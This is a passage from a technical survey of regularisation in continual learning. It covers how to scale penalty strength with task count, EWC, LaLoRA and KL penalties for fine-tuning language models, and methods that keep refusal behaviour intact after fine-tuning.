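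The rule lets an experimenter tune λ on a short sequence and scale it up for a longer one. Going from T = 10 to T = 1,000 multiplies T by 100 and ln T by 3, so λ should grow by a factor of 100/3, about 33. Karpel and colleagues recommend multiplying by 100 instead, because other quantities inside the logarithm may outweigh T. If C stands for those quantities, the factor is 100 × ln(10C)/ln(1,000C). This is about 33 for C = 1, 60 for C = 100 and close to 100 only when C is enormous.

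The choice can matter a good deal. Take α = ½ and set v_x, v_z and ‖w*‖² all to 1, with the same true weights throughout. By the exact formula, the best λ for ten tasks is 2.6. For a thousand tasks, the results are

| λ | How obtained | Loss after 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Unchanged | 0.155 |
| 87 | Multiplied by 33 | 0.0057 |
| 130 | Best value | 0.0043 |
| 260 | Multiplied by 100 | 0.024 |

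The best factor here is 50. The loss is a third higher with a factor of 33 and more than five times higher with a factor of 100. If the penalty is too strong, the learner hasn't finished learning when the sequence ends.

Karpel and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST digits, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. Every task used the same 500 training images, but with a different random 20% of the labels flipped. In some runs the rule that generated the labels also varied from task to task. For both a linear model and a network with 500 hidden units, the best strength grew roughly as T/ln T. The values the formula predicted were off, mainly because neighbouring pixels are correlated, and removing the correlations first made the linear model's results agree with the formula. Because these tasks differ only in their labels, the tests show how a penalty averages out noise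 but give little evidence about tasks that need different skills.

### Small steps in place of a penalty

A learner that takes only a few small gradient steps on each task also stays near its previous weights. For a single weight whose loss has curvature h, N steps of size γ leave a fraction (1 − γh)^N of the distance to the new optimum, or about 1 − Nγh. A penalty of strength λ leaves λ/(λ + h), or about 1 − h/λ when λ is large. The two approximations agree when λ = 1/(Nγ). For h = 1, twenty steps of size 0.01 leave 82% of the distance, and a penalty with λ = 5 leaves 83%.

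Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, proved that the best fixed step size shrinks as ln T/(NT), the inverse of the rule for λ. A step size tuned on 10 tasks should therefore be multiplied by about 0.03 for 1,000 tasks. With many tasks, the best step size gives almost the same loss as the best isotropic penalty, and training takes less compute because the learner doesn't have to train to convergence on each task. In their tests on MNIST, with ten steps per task, the best step size followed the predicted scaling for both linear models and small networks.

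Levinstein and colleagues point out that a decaying step size acts like an increasing penalty. This gives another way to interpret the "stable" training regime that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, in which the learning rate fell from task to task. The correspondence also means that a λ tuned for long training may be too strong for short training, since stopping early already limits how far the weights move.

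### When an isotropic penalty is enough

In several experimental studies, isotropic penalties performed about as well as those weighted by the Fisher information. According to the theory, isotropic penalties should do worse in two situations.

One is a large difference in curvature between directions. In another example from Li and colleagues, the new task's average squared input is 1/n in both of two directions, while the old task's is 1 in the first and 1/n² in the second, so the old task determines the first direction well and the second hardly at all. An isotropic penalty moves the weights the same fraction s of the way to the new task's solution in both directions. Forgetting is then about s² and the shortfall about (1 − s)², so their sum is at least ½ for every λ, however many examples there are. Li and colleagues conjecture that curvature information would solve such problems. It does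 in this example, because a penalty weighted by the old task's curvature moves the weights only about 1/n of the way in the first direction and almost the whole way in the second.

In Karpel and Soudry's model, the inputs have equal variance, so the diagonal Fisher information is about the same for every weight and EWC's penalty would be nearly isotropic. They proved that the isotropic penalty is the best diagonal penalty exactly when every weight's true value is equally far from its starting value, so an unequal penalty can still help if some weights have further to move than others.

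At the other extreme, only a few weights need to change, the labels have no noise, and there are fewer examples than weights. A diagonal penalty can then let those few weights change and hold the rest in place, while an isotropic penalty spreads the change over all of them. After a single task, the isotropic penalty's loss can be arbitrarily many times the diagonal penalty's, even at the isotropic penalty's best λ.

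Using this advantage requires knowing which weights must change for the new task. In Karpel and Soudry's experiment with a sparse target on MNIST inputs, the best diagonal penalty clearly beat the isotropic one, but they calculated that penalty from the true weights. The Fisher information from old tasks can't replace that knowledge, because it measures only how much the old tasks depend on each weight.

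Karpel, Evron and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime*, looked for a penalty that identifies the relevant weights automatically. They first extended the T/ln T rule to logistic regression, where the excess loss under the best isotropic penalty falls as ln T/T. Penalising the absolute size of each weight's change, instead of its square, gave lower error when few weights mattered. But the error under the absolute penalty falls no faster than 1/(ln T)² on long sequences, so the squared penalty eventually gives lower error.

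### Rising strength and growing rigidity

The advice to raise λ with the number of tasks seems to contradict the work on rigidity, where Kim, for example, suggests lowering λ as tasks accumulate. Much of the conflict arises because λ multiplies different things. An isotropic penalty of fixed strength stays equally stiff across tasks, while a summed precision grows with every task, so the penalty stiffens even when λ stays the same.

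Take again one weight and tasks of equal curvature 1. The weight stays at the exact average of all the optima so far if task t moves it 1/t of the way, which takes a penalty with a total precision of t − 1:

| Task | Share moved for an exact average | Isotropic strength needed | Summed precision at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 99 | 99 |

The experimenter has to raise the strength of an isotropic penalty by hand, whereas the online Laplace approximation raises it automatically by summing the curvatures. Applying the rising schedule to the summed precision as well would give 99 × 99 = 9,801 on task 100, and the weight would hardly move.

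The best fixed strength is lower than the final value of t − 1 because it also has to work for early tasks. Suppose each task's optimum is a noisy measurement of one true value, with noise variance 1, and the weight starts at a squared distance of 1 from that value. Over 100 tasks, the best fixed strength is about a third of the final value in the table, and the squared error ends at 0.017, compared with 0.010 for the exact average. Choosing the best fixed strength also requires knowing the number of tasks in advance.

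Levinstein and colleagues note that EWC's importances tend to start low and may grow during a sequence. The regression results suggest that the weak early penalty can help in a long sequence, when most of the learning is still ahead, although some researchers have treated it as a defect and corrected for it.

The theoretical results still conflict when old tasks stop being relevant. The T/ln T rule assumes that every task counts equally and that the true weights scatter around a fixed mean. Karpel and Soudry also considered true weights that rise and fall in a regular cycle, and scored the learner on tasks at the same point in the cycle as the last one. In their calculations, the best step size then stayed above zero regardless of the number of tasks, so the matching penalty would stop growing. The learner has to keep changing its weights to follow the cycle, much as it does when the true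 weights drift.

### Calculating the balance from the data

A learner can also calculate how far to move after it has trained on the new task. *BECAME* (2025) does this by merging two sets of weights. Let Δ be the vector from the old weights to weights trained freely on the new task, and let κ be the share of Δ that the merged model keeps. If Λ is the stored precision and H the new task's curvature, the Laplace approximation gives a total loss of

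½κ² ΔᵀΛΔ + ½(1 − κ)² ΔᵀHΔ

apart from a constant. The minimum is at

κ = ΔᵀHΔ / Δᵀ(H + Λ)Δ

With one weight, this share is h/(a + h), the same as under a penalty with λ = 1. There is no multiplier to tune, and an error in scale cancels if it affects the old and new Fisher information equally.

With many weights, a single κ is a crude substitute for a separate share in each direction. Suppose the old curvatures are 100 and 0.01, the new ones are both 1, and the new optimum is at distance 1 in each direction. Then κ is about 0.02, and the merged model barely moves, even in the direction where the old loss is nearly flat. The losses on the two tasks add up to 0.98, compared with 0.50 under the full quadratic penalty.

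*BECAME* avoids most of this loss by training in two stages and merging the results. The first stage uses gradient projection, which allows only changes that hardly affect the network's outputs on old inputs. The second stage trains freely from there. In the example, the first stage moves the weights along the flat direction, so the merge only has to set their position along the stiff one, and the sum of the losses falls to 0.50.

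The method's benefit is clearest without the projection stage. The table compares ways of choosing the merged weights on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, and on MiniImageNet, a set of larger photographs, split into twenty. "Change" is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the network learned them, in percentage points.

| Merging rule | CIFAR-100, final accuracy | Change | MiniImageNet, final accuracy | Change |
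|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 58.0% | −20.2 | 57.1% | −10.9 |
| Share of 1/t | 60.7% | −1.4 | 47.5% | +0.9 |
| Fixed share (CoMA) | 64.4% | −9.8 | 61.0% | −5.0 |
| Fisher-weighted average (CoFiMA) | 61.2% | −0.4 | 62.3% | −1.4 |
| *BECAME* | 65.0% | −1.3 | 64.8% | −2.1 |

On MiniImageNet, the 1/t rule prevented forgetting, but final accuracy was almost ten points lower than with no merging, so the network must have learned much less of each new task. The calculated share did best on both benchmarks. Its lead over CoMA and CoFiMA may be partly due to tuning, because those methods ran with settings from their original papers, which used pretrained networks.

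Adding the merge to gradient projection raised accuracy from 71.8% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 63.9% to 67.6% on MiniImageNet. When the researchers tried shares from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, total training loss was lowest at the calculated value.

Accuracy rose only from 84.7% to 84.9% on a sequence of five different image datasets. The network did poorly on one of them, CIFAR-10, and the merge gave that dataset too much influence, probably because uncertain predictions raise the Fisher information.

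## Curvature penalties in the further training of language models

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers themselves trained the network on the old tasks, so they could measure the curvature on the same data. People who fine-tune a language model usually start from weights that a company trained on text it has not released, so they must estimate the curvature from substitute data. The "old task" is also much broader, because it includes everything the model could do before fine-tuning, and no set of tests covers all of that.

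Bayes' rule is of little help in choosing λ here. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If someone fine-tunes one of them on 1.5 million tokens, and the program averages losses and curvatures over tokens, Bayes' rule gives λ = N_old/N_new, or ten million. This value suits a user who cares equally about each token of the original text and of the new task. Most people fine-tune a model because they care far more about the new task, so they have to choose λ based on how much old ability they are willing to lose.

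Storage is another obstacle. The full curvature matrix is far too big to store, and even a diagonal penalty needs a precision and an old value for every weight that training can change. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, put the storage at 216 gigabytes per task for a model with 27 billion weights, if training can change all of them.

### Measuring curvature on adapters alone

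Low-rank adapters make the penalty affordable. They leave a large weight matrix W_0 frozen and add the product of two small matrices, so the layer computes

output = W_0 x + BAx

If W_0 has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns and the adapter has rank 16, then A is 16 × 3,072 and B is 3,072 × 16. Training changes 98,304 numbers instead of 9.4 million. A starts as random noise and B starts at zero, so BA starts at zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

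In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa and colleagues propose LaLoRA, which fits a Laplace approximation to the adapters and ignores the frozen weights. The previous mean is the adapters' starting point. To estimate the precision, the program takes one batch from each of three public multiple-choice datasets: WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to), ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues). It squares each batch's gradient, which gives the batched version of the empirical Fisher, and adds the three results.

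With four examples per batch, the estimate uses twelve examples and takes under three seconds. The penalty then adds 0.006 seconds to a training step of about 0.8 seconds.

### Six orders of magnitude of λ

Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for 15 passes over GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured old abilities by the average accuracy on the three question sets. For comparison, they also tested an isotropic penalty on the adapter weights. All figures are averages over three runs:

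| Penalty | λ | Old abilities | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA | 1 | 62.7% | 26.2% |
| LaLoRA | 10 | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| LaLoRA | 100 | 64.0% | 24.6% |
| LaLoRA | 1,000 | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA | 10,000 | 65.2% | 25.8% |
| LaLoRA | 100,000 | 65.7% | 24.9% |
| LaLoRA | 1,000,000 | 65.9% | 22.3% |
| Isotropic | 0.0005 | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Isotropic | 0.001 | 64.5% | 22.6% |
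| Isotropic | 0.01 | 65.7% | 19.1% |
| Isotropic | 0.1 | 65.7% | 18.4% |

The team used separate validation data to choose two values of λ for each method. They chose one for stability, using only the score on old abilities, and one for plasticity, using a combined score in which the new task counted for 70%. For LaLoRA, the stability value was λ = 1,000 (64.9% on old abilities and 24.0% on the new task) and the plasticity value was λ = 10 (63.5% and 25.3%). For the isotropic penalty, the values were λ = 0.1 (65.7% and 18.4%) and λ = 0.0005 (63.3% and 24.8%).

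At the plasticity settings, the two penalties performed almost equally. The stability settings are harder to compare, because the isotropic penalty kept more of the old abilities and learned less. LaLoRA at λ = 100,000 is a better match, since it scored the same 65.7% on old abilities as the isotropic penalty. It solved 24.9% of the mathematics problems, about six points more. Curvature information therefore helped mainly when the penalty was strong, which fits the theory that an isotropic penalty does badly when curvature differs greatly between directions.

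Scores on old abilities rose with every increase in λ, but by only 3.2 points over a millionfold range. Accuracy on the new task varied by a point or two between runs and did not clearly fall until λ = 1,000,000. With the isotropic penalty, the score on old abilities levelled off at 65.7%, which is probably close to the original model's score. If so, LaLoRA at λ = 100,000 lost almost nothing on these tests.

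Using curvature helped less on MATH, a harder set of problems. Plain adapters ended at 58.8% on old abilities and 7.8% on the new task, and LaLoRA with λ = 100 raised these to 63.2% and 9.9%. With strong penalties, though, the isotropic version was at least as good as LaLoRA, scoring 65.7% on old abilities and 7.6% on the new task, against LaLoRA's 65.9% and 6.6%.

On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, tuned on GSM-8K, LaLoRA with λ = 5,000 raised the score for old abilities from 61.6% to 70.6% and for the new task from 34.9% to 40.9%. The improvement in both suggests that the plain model had overfitted, and its accuracy on the new task peaked after seven of the 15 passes. Part of LaLoRA's benefit therefore probably came from ordinary regularisation.

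Using the same three question sets to estimate the curvature and to test for forgetting could make the method look more effective than it is. Sliwa and colleagues checked this by estimating the curvature from one set at a time. Using WinoGrande or ARC Challenge alone still reduced forgetting on all three. But the three sets resemble one another, and the experiment provides little evidence about abilities such as translation or programming.

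### Which weights moved

The team sorted the adapter weights by precision and measured how far each group moved on average:

| Group | Number of weights | Average precision | Change, plain | Change, LaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2,752,512 | 0 | 0.0197 | 0.0249 |
| Middle | 1,376,256 | 0.00001 | 0.0201 | 0.0009 |
| Top 10% | 458,752 | 0.0015 | 0.0145 | 0.0001 |

The zeros come from the A matrices. While B is zero, changing A has no effect on the model's output, so A's gradients and precision are also zero. The lowest group has exactly as many weights as all the A matrices together: 28 layers, two adapters per layer, and 16 × 3,072 weights in each A. The penalty therefore leaves every A free and acts only on B. This is a simpler explanation of the zeros than Sliwa and colleagues' conclusion that the low-curvature directions offer enough room to learn the new task.

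Training can therefore reduce the penalty without reducing the rise in the old loss. Suppose A and B each contain one number, so the adapter changes a weight by ab, and the old loss rises by ½ × 100 × (ab)². Training starts at a = 0.5 and b = 0. The curvature with respect to b is 100 × 0.5² = 25, so the penalty at λ = 1 is ½ × 25 × b². If training reaches a = 1 and b = 0.1, the old loss has risen by 0.5, but the penalty is 0.125. At a = 10 and b = 0.01, ab is still 0.1, so the model is the same, but the penalty is only 0.00125.

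In principle, training could avoid almost the whole penalty by enlarging A and shrinking B. That would take many steps, and the A weights moved only about a quarter further with LaLoRA than without it. Still, this rescaling may be one reason why large increases in λ had small effects. It also complicates the comparison with the isotropic penalty, which constrains both A and B. An isotropic penalty on B alone would show how much of LaLoRA's advantage comes from leaving A unconstrained.

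Within B, the precision affected how much the weights changed. The 10% of weights with the highest precision moved about seven times less than the middle group with LaLoRA, but only 1.4 times less without it.

### Why richer curvature did not help

Kronecker-factored precisions did worse than diagonal ones on the adapters, although they had clearly beaten them in Ritter and colleagues' experiments. Sliwa and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Each entry of BA is a sum of 16 products, one per unit of rank. A diagonal precision gives each product its own uncertainty, but the Kronecker-factored version combines all 16 uncertainties into one number that scales the whole matrix, so it can't separate products that matter to old abilities from those that don't.

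Their derivation divides by A's precision, which is zero at the starting point, so it can't be the full explanation. Twelve examples are also very few for estimating how 3,072 inputs vary together. The search over λ was much narrower for the Kronecker-factored version, from 0.05 to 0.35, so a better value may lie outside that range.

### EWC over eight and ten tasks

LaLoRA's experiments have one old task and one new one. Ning and colleagues applied EWC to longer sequences, training adapters with 864 million weights on Gemma-2 9B, a model from Google. The first sequence, TRACE, has eight very different tasks, including code completion, arithmetic and simplifying German text. They tried four values of λ on validation data:

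| λ | Average score after all eight tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 |
| 100 | 0.554 |
| 1,000 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 0.360 |

On the test data, the model without a penalty kept 69% of each task's score on average and ended at 0.379. With λ = 100, it kept 90%, ended at 0.524, and learned new tasks as well as it did without the penalty. With λ = 10,000, it kept 99%, but its average score on tasks it had just learned fell from 0.584 to 0.412.

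EWC helped much less elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B kept 92% of its scores on the same tasks without any penalty, and EWC raised its final score only from 0.556 to 0.564. On ten biomedical tasks, Gemma ended at 0.477 with EWC and 0.482 without it. The team reused λ = 100 from TRACE without retuning it, so a different value might have worked better.

Borrowing a value of λ from another paper would be even riskier. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) uses EWC with λ = 0.5. Both papers omit the usual factor of ½, so its penalty is 200 times weaker than Ning and colleagues' if the Fisher information has the same scale in both.

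Ning and colleagues argue that tuning λ cannot solve the problem, because each weight contributes to many unrelated concepts. To test this, they found the 5% of neurons with the highest Fisher information for one task and measured how much protecting them would constrain the features that another task uses. Protection constrained the other task's features 91% to 96% as strongly as the protected task's own. This result supports the argument only indirectly, because they measured selected neurons rather than the adapter weights that EWC penalised.

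Their alternative penalises changes in features instead of weights. It finds the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It stores no old data and scored 0.539 on TRACE at the end of training, against 0.524 for EWC, but this difference is within the variation between runs. Changing how much each example counts towards the Fisher information, as Wiest's normalisation does, had also made little difference on language tasks.

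### Penalising changes in the output

A penalty can also act directly on the model's predictions. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, minimise

new loss + KL coefficient × KL(new predictions ‖ original predictions)

For small weight changes, the KL penalty is close to an EWC penalty that uses the full Fisher information instead of its diagonal, with the KL coefficient in place of λ. Unlike EWC, it needs no stored precision, and it stays accurate when the weights move far because it uses the divergence itself instead of a quadratic approximation. It requires running the original model at every step, but with adapters this needs no second copy, since switching them off restores the original.

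The two penalties also measure change on different inputs. EWC's Fisher information comes from old data or a substitute, while the KL penalty compares predictions on the new task's inputs. A model could keep its predictions on those inputs and still change elsewhere, so Riemer and colleagues added replay, mixing in passages from an open collection of web pages for the model to predict. These passages substituted for the text the model's developer had used.

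They fine-tuned four Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, separately on five tasks such as writing headlines and simplifying text, with 1,000 examples per task. Forgetting is the fall in the average score on six general tests. Gain is the rise in how closely the answers on the new task match reference answers. The table averages over models and tasks, and replay means one web passage for each new example:

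| KL coefficient | Forgetting, no replay | Gain, no replay | Forgetting, replay | Gain, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The KL coefficient produces the same trade-off as λ. At 0.001, it nearly halves forgetting without reducing the gain on the new task. At 0.01, it removes most of the forgetting but also more than a quarter of the gain. Replay alone cuts forgetting by about two thirds and hardly affects the gain, though it doubles the amount of training. With replay and a coefficient of 0.001, the model learns the new task as well as with plain fine-tuning and forgets less than a fifth as much.

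Larger models forgot more. Plain fine-tuning lowered the general score by 9.3 points for the smallest model and by 20.9 for the largest, which ended slightly below the smallest model's original score. The team chose the learning rate in trials with the 3-billion-weight model and used it for every size, so it may have been too high for the largest. With a coefficient of 0.01 and no replay, the largest model lost only 2.0 points.

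### Keeping safety training

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo this even when the new data are harmless. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the refusals as the old task. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned adapters on mathematics, on judging whether film reviews were positive, or on code. "Harmful" is the percentage of harmful requests that the model then complied with, and "score" is its accuracy on the new task:

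| Method | Mathematics: harmful | Mathematics: score | Reviews: harmful | Reviews: score | Code: harmful | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Matching internal activity | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Replay with old outputs | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

EWC reduced harmful answers on every task, but it was too weak on mathematics and too strong on code, where the model lost more than half its score. Alssum and colleagues kept their training settings fixed across tasks. If that included λ, tuning it for each task would have improved EWC's results, although each λ would still trade task performance against fewer harmful answers. The model is probably also very confident about the refusals it has just learned, so the Fisher information may give them little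 protection.

Both of the other methods did much better on mathematics and code. One keeps the model's last-layer activations close to their old values on the new task's inputs. The other stores a set of safety examples 5% as large as the new data and trains the model to reproduce its old outputs on them.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) shows mathematically why the choice of inputs matters. If the original model is optimal on its safety data, the damage equals the divergence between its outputs on those data before and after fine-tuning, and those data may look nothing like the fine-tuning data. Alssum and colleagues tested a related case by adding harmful examples to the mathematics data. When these made up 20% of the data, the model that matched internal activity on the new inputs complied with 55.6% of harmful requests, compared with 3.5% for the model that replayed safety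 examples.

### A hundred rounds of training

*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* trains a language model on a much longer sequence of 100 small sets of questions and answers. With plain training, the model answered 1.2% of all the questions at the end. The best single method raised this to 8.1%. The model reached 34.9% when training combined a weight penalty, replay of text that the model had generated itself, matching the previous model's predictions, and merging each adapter into the main weights before starting a new one.

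The full test used Synaptic Intelligence as its weight penalty, not EWC. On three collections of questions, adding this penalty raised the final score by an average of 0.3, 5.8 and 6.3 percentage points, compared with 9.5, 18.5 and 19.3 for replay. The preliminary search included online EWC, but no method used alone reached the 50-task stage.

Merging creates a problem for any penalty on adapter weights. After each task, the program adds BA to the large matrix and starts a new A and B, but the penalty still applies the importances stored for the old ones. The penalty and merging partly cancelled each other's benefits on random symbol associations, but not on questions in ordinary language. A penalty on the large matrix itself would stay valid after merging, but it would need a precision for every entry, which the adapters were meant to avoid.

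These results favour replay, even with substitute text, as the main protection for a model that will go through many rounds of training, with a weight penalty added because it needs few extra resources. The penalty is most useful when a developer can measure the curvature once but cannot keep using old examples. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that companies publish a Laplace approximation alongside a model's weights, so that users can protect its abilities without seeing the original data.

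The evidence for this comes from fairly small models and short task sequences. The EWC and LaLoRA experiments used models with at most 9 billion weights, trained only their adapters, and covered at most ten tasks. The KL results extend to models with 14 billion weights, but with a single new task each time. In the 100-task experiment, the model lost much of its general ability in mathematics and factual knowledge under every method, including those that best preserved the new answers.
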